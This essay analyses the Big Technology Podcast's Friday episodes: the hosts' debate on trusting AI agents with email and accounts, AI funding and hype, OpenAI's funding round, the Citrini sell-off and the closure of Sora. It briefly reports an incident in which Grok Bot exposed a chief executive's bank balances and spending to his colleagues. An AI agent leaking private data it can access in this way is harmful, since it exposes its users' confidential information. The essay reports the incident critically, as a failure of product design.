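The hosts' disagreement about trust became explicit on 27 February, after they discussed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Kantrowitz said that Claude Code had built useful internal tools for him, but that he hadn't "drank the Kool Aid" as Roy had. He said Roy believed that agents would eventually be good enough to "take the shots", while his own view was, "If we're gonna have to shoot, let a human do it." Roy called this a reasonable description and joked that product versus model was a more tasteful subject for a regular debate.

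A month later they had the same argument about email. Kantrowitz wanted an agent to do "all these cool things" for him but did not trust one with his Gmail, calendar or desktop. He noted that even the tools' providers recommend precautions, such as running the agent on a separate machine, and asked whether people would ever get over that barrier.

"Yeah, 100%," Roy said, then qualified his answer. At seven every evening, an agent sends him a list of his unanswered emails, with a suggested reply to each based on his entire Gmail history. He doesn't let the agent send the replies, but he could imagine doing so one day, because trust "comes with time and quality" as people adjust the replies and learn which questions an agent will answer badly.

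Roy's routine is good evidence because he described it against his own interest. He spends his days building agents and once came third in an internal Writer report on how much AI each employee used, yet he still checks every reply himself. In practice, the two hosts differ less than they seem to, since neither lets an agent write to other people unsupervised.

They do differ over access. Roy's agent can read years of his correspondence, which Kantrowitz would not allow. Checking the drafts protects Roy from an embarrassing reply, but not from a leak of what the agent has read. His theory of how trust grows has a similar gap, because a month of good drafts is a fair reason to expect another good draft but little evidence against a rare and serious failure.

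### Roy's forecast, one year later

Roy says he predicted in about October 2025 that the next big trend would be autonomous office work, in which agents fetch files from one system, process them and pass the results to another. In February he stood by the prediction, though he admitted to "talking my book". In March, when OpenAI was closing its video app Sora to concentrate on this kind of work, he said he would "take the win". He hadn't expected OpenAI to reorganise its whole strategy around agents before a stock-market listing.

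Roy's prediction was right about what companies would build and sell. Kantrowitz had already conceded a week earlier, and by the autumn Meta and Musk were also offering agents to the public. Roy's job at Writer helped him see this coming. The company had started building its own version in June 2025, about four months before he made the prediction, so he had watched the technology work before most people could try it. His job also gave him a strong incentive to say that the technology would succeed.

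It is less clear whether agents do office work well enough to change how companies perform. On 28 October 2026, Kantrowitz interviewed Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, about why AI's advances had not yet produced massive productivity gains across the economy. According to the podcast's description, Mollick argued that companies must fundamentally rethink how they operate, and discussed where some were already seeing returns.

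The 9 October edition listed two failures. In one, Meta's Muse booked the wrong doctor. The description gives no details, but the task resembles one Kantrowitz proposed in March, when he imagined an always-on assistant that deals with hospitals and insurance companies. A user who had to approve the booking might have caught the mistake, just as Roy can catch a bad reply.

The other failure, which was harder to catch, involved Grok Bot. It became able to connect to bank, card and investment accounts in late September, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Bot's Finance Integration Puts AI Inside Your Bank and Brokerage* (2026). Less than two weeks later, *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) reported that it had exposed the bank balances and spending of Shane Mac, a technology chief executive, to his colleagues after agents shared one cloud computer.

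Two incidents can't show how often agents fail, so they don't refute Roy's expectation that trust will grow. But the leak supports Kantrowitz's caution about access, because the damage came from what the agent could see. It also bears on the hosts' argument about whether the product or the model matters more. Which computer an agent runs on and who shares it are product decisions, and a stronger model would not necessarily have kept Mac's finances private.

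## Funding, hype and what a weekly recap makes room for

In their arguments about products and agents, the hosts assume that AI will keep improving and that investors will keep paying for it. Since early 2024, they have also spent many Friday episodes doubting one assumption or the other.

### Slowdowns that didn't last

The 15 March 2024 episode, *Is AI Slowing Down?, Trouble at Tesla, Kate Middleton’s Bad At Photoshop* (2024), began with sales leaders at Google and Amazon tempering expectations about AI. That is a worrying sign, because salespeople don't usually ask customers to expect less. In September the hosts discussed a "subprime" AI crisis, a comparison with the cheap mortgages that went bad before the 2008 financial crisis, and asked whether companies building on AI would carry on if prices rose (Big Technology Podcast, 2024).

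Prices moved in the opposite direction, and by 30 October 2026 falling AI costs were a Friday topic. Some customers' bills still grew because they used so much more AI. The 29 May 2026 episode opened with companies reconsidering their AI spending after their token use rose sharply. Big Technology also lists a claim that only 18% of tokens went on things that shipped.

In November 2024 the doubt was about the technology itself. Kantrowitz's topics for one edition include why researchers thought the methods for training generative AI might be reaching a plateau, and "Will reasoning save the day?" Reasoning models work through a problem in steps before they answer, and OpenAI had released its first, o1, two months earlier. Reasoning largely did keep progress going. By March 2026 OpenAI was concentrating on its reasoning models, and Mythos's results in the British government's hacking tests that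 April showed models were still improving. The researchers may still have been right that the older method was giving smaller returns.

The same doubt returned in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and many users found it a smaller step than they had been led to expect. That autumn OpenAI became a public benefit corporation and renegotiated its partnership with Microsoft, and the hosts asked "Is AGI dead?" AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most things people can. They spent less than two and a half minutes on the question and about eight on OpenAI's goal of building automated AI researchers. In December they asked whether the AGI dream was over, right after discussing OpenAI's plan to put business customers first in 2026, according to Big Technology Podcast's *OpenAI’s 2026 Priority, Disney’s AI Play, Datacenter Buildout Trouble*. But a company can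 sell office software and pursue AGI at the same time. In the interview that Kantrowitz (2026) released on 1 April, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said AGI was 70–80% achieved. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but OpenAI clearly hadn't dropped the goal.

On 27 March 2026 Kantrowitz suggested why progress can look slow from one week to the next. He said that he and Roy kept reviewing updates that seemed incremental, yet the flaws of the original ChatGPT had gradually been patched. He compared this to earning 6% on an investment and then another 6% on the larger sum. At that rate money doubles in twelve periods, though the gain in any one period looks small. When he wondered whether he was being too optimistic, Roy called the view realistic and blamed marketing for the disappointment, since the labs had presented every model as a revolution. Roy would have preferred plain release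 notes, but Kantrowitz said the labs would never speak that way.

The comparison with interest works only if each improvement makes the next one worth more, which is true of long tasks but not of every fix. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a 20-step task without a mistake about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it will do so about 82% of the time. A four-point gain, which would hardly merit a segment on the show, more than doubles the number of finished tasks. The 32-step network attack that Mythos completed in April is one such task.

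### From doubts about models to doubts about money

The Big Technology Podcast's predictions for 2026, published at the end of 2025, include an "AI infrastructure washout". Nothing like it had happened by 1 May, when the hosts discussed how cloud services had "crushed" their earnings. But in mid-October shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell, and Meta's fell a week later on worries about its fundraising and debt. On 23 October the hosts asked whether any money was left to fund AI. On 30 October, after poor results from the largest technology companies, they asked whether Wall Street was done with the AI trade.

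The 6 November edition, which has "AI Stockpocalypse" in its title, came a day after the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5%, according to The Next Web's "AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months..." (November 2026). The hosts asked whether Anthropic's stock-market listing would still go ahead as planned, and it did. Dario Amodei spoke at the opening bell, according to Daily Tech News Show's *Anthropic Swears They’ll Do AI Safely*, published on 19 November. A day later, in *Machine Gods*, Roose and Newton (2026) called the listing record-breaking.

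The same edition included the question about Anthropic and recursive self-improvement, so by then the hosts could doubt that investors would keep funding AI and, in the same episode, wonder whether AI was about to improve itself. A fall in share prices is weak evidence of what the models can do, although a long shortage of money would eventually slow the training of new ones.

### Six weeks of advertising and a $100 million business

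Roy's most consistent financial complaint is about ARR. On 27 February 2026 he objected that companies annualize a good month's revenue, and he joked that some might be multiplying a single day by 365. He wanted investors to look at whether customers stay. Kantrowitz agreed that companies had been inflating the figure.

A month later Kantrowitz mentioned that advertising in ChatGPT had reached an annualized rate of $100 million. "That one killed me," Roy said, because the product was six weeks old. He guessed that OpenAI had actually taken in nine or ten million dollars. Kantrowitz promised to keep talking about annualized rates on the show to annoy him. The arithmetic supports Roy's guess. Six weeks at that rate would bring in about $11.5 million, and if sales had climbed steadily from zero, the total would be about half that.

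Roy is right that the number doesn't show whether advertisers will come back. But annualizing can also make a business look too small. Fortune (November 2026) reported in "Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter..." that Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Multiplying the first figure by four gives $5.6 billion a year, about a third of what Anthropic took in during the later quarter alone. An annualized figure is a reasonable measure of how big a business is now, but it is misleading when a company offers it as a forecast. Six weeks of sales are too few to predict whether revenue will rise or fall.

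### OpenAI's $110 billion round

Talk of a giant OpenAI funding round had gone on for weeks before the company announced $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank on 27 February. Kantrowitz and Stephen Morris had discussed $100 billion in funding, possibly half of it from Amazon, in an edition of Big Technology Podcast that appears next to *The Moltbook Uprising, NVIDIA’s OpenAI Pullback, Apple’s Conundrum*. In August 2024, the hosts had discussed OpenAI raising money at a valuation of $100 billion, which was less than the amount it later announced in this single round.

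Roy said it was impossible to tell how large the round was. Amazon had committed up to $50 billion, but The Information reported that Amazon's decision could depend on whether OpenAI went public or reached AGI, which the deal defined only loosely. Without Amazon, the round would be $60 billion. Kantrowitz added that there was a big difference between intending to invest and investing, since Nvidia had once talked of investing $100 billion in OpenAI and was now investing $30 billion.

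Roy was delighted that a declaration of AGI might unlock tens of billions of dollars, as it had in OpenAI's older agreement with Microsoft. He reminded listeners that the show's own benchmark for AGI is Waymo operating driverless taxis in New York City. The benchmark is a joke, but it is also a fair criticism of the contract, because OpenAI and Amazon could argue for years over whether a model is generally intelligent, while anyone in New York can see whether a taxi has a driver. OpenAI and Microsoft have since scrapped their AGI clause, which Kantrowitz discussed with M.G. Siegler in May.

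The cloud contract made the deal circular. OpenAI already had a $38 billion agreement to buy computing from Amazon and was expanding it by $100 billion over eight years. "It's going to get 50 from Amazon," Kantrowitz said, and would put back either $100 billion or $138 billion. The expansion costs OpenAI an average of $12.5 billion a year, so Amazon's full $50 billion investment would cover the first four years. Amazon would record the payments as cloud revenue, even though it had supplied the money. Such deals worry investors because they might mistake that revenue for independent demand.

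However, the second $50 billion has to come from OpenAI's customers or other investors. Sam Altman had said on television that day that the deal would only work if revenue rose, and Kantrowitz agreed. The risk is greater than the circularity alone suggests, because if revenue doesn't rise, Amazon will lose both as a shareholder and as a supplier that has built data centres for a customer who can't pay.

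The hosts spent only about five minutes on all this, after 24 on the Pentagon. Roy remarked that they could hurry past a $110 billion funding round only in February 2026. They returned to the subject on 29 May and spent nearly eight minutes on circular financing, a problem that "is real", according to the episode description.

### The Citrini sell-off

The last story on 27 February was about a Citrini Research paper that had set off a stock market fall that week. The paper describes an imagined crisis in 2028. Companies replace office workers with AI, the workers can no longer pay their mortgages, and spending falls. AI agents cancel people's forgotten subscriptions and dispute their fees, which hurts companies that depend on customers not bothering to do either. Private equity firms that own such companies get into trouble, and the former office workers compete for manual jobs.

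Kantrowitz disliked the paper because nobody in it does anything new. He expected people who lost their jobs to build things with the same tools. He also cited a rebuttal from Citadel, which had found that job ads for software developers on Indeed were growing faster than job ads overall. Roy added the example of photography, where phone cameras created new demand for professional pictures rather than wiping out the trade. He liked the idea of an agent that cancels unused subscriptions, and said it would be more frightening to discover that the American economy depended on people forgetting them.

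The job figures and the photographers prove little. Job advertisements can grow fast from a low base, and not every advertisement leads to a hire. The paper was also about 2028, so hiring in early 2026 could not refute it.

The hosts did better on the sell-off itself. Roy thought share prices had risen so far for so long that nervous investors used the paper as an excuse to sell. That would explain how speculation with no new facts about any company could move prices. "Just not a Substack," he pleaded, meaning that markets shouldn't fall over a newsletter. Investors may instead have noticed a risk they hadn't considered, and it's impossible to tell from the fall alone which happened.

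The same episode included a small example of the mechanism the paper describes. Jack Dorsey's payments company, Block, was laying off 4,000 people, about half its staff, and Dorsey said AI had made the company efficient enough to manage without them. Its shares rose 14%. Roy called the explanation a "cop out", since Block had hired heavily during the pandemic and its growth had slowed. Investors rewarded Block for cutting jobs in the same week that they sold shares over a story about what happens when every company cuts them. The two reactions are consistent, because the company that cuts jobs keeps the savings while other businesses lose customers. The hosts returned to the question on 8 May, asking whether AI layoffs were real or "cope".

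### What filled five Fridays in autumn 2026

The descriptions that the Big Technology Podcast published for the five Friday editions from 9 October to 6 November contain 52 numbered topics. The table below puts each topic in one group only:

- Money and markets covers share prices, company finances, funding, deals, prices and competition for customers.
- Products covers models, apps and devices, and how companies choose between them.
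- Safety and security covers accidents, leaks, spying, hacking, self-improving AI and any topic that mentions safety.
- Other matters covers everything else, including politics.

A joke goes with the subject it is about.

| Edition | Money and markets | Products | Safety and security | Other matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 16 October | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 23 October | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
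| 30 October | 8 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 November | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 23 (44%) | 11 (21%) | 10 (19%) | 8 (15%) |

Five of the money topics, such as the slowdown in Claude Code downloads, could go in other groups, but the remaining 18 would still be the largest group. The safety and security group is broader than its name may suggest. Three of its ten topics are about a flaw in PHP and other security problems, three are about a recording device found at OpenAI and the use of seduction in spying, and two are about agents that made mistakes. The other two are about RSI and whether a ban on data centres would make labs cut back on safety.

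These figures describe only five weeks, in which Anthropic was about to go public, the big technology companies reported their results, share prices fell and the United States held an election. The five editions in May 2026 also contain 52 topics, by Kantrowitz's listing. About as many concern money as in the other five weeks, but only two clearly concern safety or security: Mythos's value for cybersecurity and whether to connect Gmail to ChatGPT. The counts also don't show how long the hosts spent on each topic. In the autumn 2025 edition about whether AGI was dead, a single topic, on OpenAI employees who didn't want to be "engagement farmers", lasted nearly ten minutes.

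### Six minutes a story

The five autumn editions ran for about 295 minutes in total, so each topic averaged a little under six minutes, including advertisements. That is enough time to say what happened and exchange opinions. That format suits an earnings report better than a risk that may take years to appear and produces no news in most weeks.

Longer discussions of risk therefore tend to come with a guest or on another day. Steven Adler joined the hosts in February for an edition largely about safety. On 23 October, Alex Stamos covered three of the eleven topics, explaining why the PHP flaw would do long-term damage and how people and companies could protect themselves. Kantrowitz also did two interviews outside the Friday episodes. A week before Stamos appeared, he spent an hour with Kevin Roose discussing AGI and whether an industry full of rivalry and mistrust can be trusted to build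 it. In June, he interviewed the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks superintelligence may come sooner than many expect.

The show does discuss risk at length when it makes news, so which risks get that time depends on the week's events. Kantrowitz and Roy talked about the Pentagon and Anthropic for 24 minutes without a guest, for example, because it was the biggest story of the week.

Kantrowitz's interviews also affect the choice of stories. After he spoke to Sundar Pichai, the first four topics of the next Friday edition were about Google's plans, and another edition lists a recap of his Sam Altman interview as its first item. These segments give listeners a second opinion on what an executive said, usually from Roy, who wasn't at the interview. They also give more of the hour to companies that grant interviews.

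### What access added to the Sora story

OpenAI's closure of its video app Sora in March 2026 shows both the value and the danger of this access. On 20 March Kantrowitz had interpreted OpenAI's retreat from side projects as choosing business customers over consumers. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was closing Sora and its developer version, and that ChatGPT would not get video either. Kantrowitz began with his own guesses, that perhaps most people would rather watch videos than make them or that the videos all looked the same.

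Kantrowitz then said he had met Greg Brockman the day before. Brockman had told him that Sora's models were "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT reasoning models, and that OpenAI found it very hard to pursue both. Sora belonged with "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves. Kantrowitz dropped his earlier interpretation that OpenAI was choosing between consumers and businesses, saying that was "not what it is at all".

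Brockman's account explains two decisions that the earlier one doesn't. OpenAI kept image generation, which consumers enjoy, in ChatGPT, and Brockman said it did so because the feature runs on the same technology as the GPT models. OpenAI also withdrew Sora from developers, who are business customers. Roy said the retailers he meets through his work were still very interested in AI video, so OpenAI was giving up some business demand.

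Still, Brockman is a company president explaining the closure of Sora, which had reached number one in the App Store and then faded from view. Saying the company chose to focus is more flattering than saying people stopped using the app, especially before a stock-market listing. Both could be true, since a popular Sora would have been harder to close. But Kantrowitz presented Brockman's version as the real reason and hardly returned to his own guesses. He also held back some of what he had heard and asked listeners to tune in the following Wednesday, so the segment was partly an advertisement for the interview.

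Roy was less persuaded. He accepted that OpenAI was focusing but still thought, as he had a week earlier, that giving up on consumers was a mistake. Brockman's technical reason explains why OpenAI couldn't do everything, but it doesn't address Roy's objection, which was about what OpenAI chose to drop.

### Sponsors and reception

Some of the show's advertisers sell AI or want customers who do. The 27 February episode carried an advertisement for Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work, and a month later Kantrowitz read one recommending .tech web addresses to start-ups. Other sponsors, such as a car insurer and a jobs site, have no particular connection with AI. In December 2025, before the Copilot advertisement ran, the hosts discussed Copilot "falling out of favor". One critical segment doesn't prove that sponsors have no influence on the show, but nothing in these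 episodes suggests that they do.

The Friday edition appears to have received no substantial published review or criticism. Three listener reviews on the podcast's Apple Podcasts page praise the programme as balanced, informative and well connected. Only one names both Kantrowitz and Roy, and its writer doesn't always agree with them but respects their "fairness and integrity". Most people who leave reviews like these already enjoy the show, so the reviews are weak evidence of how accurate or fair it is.
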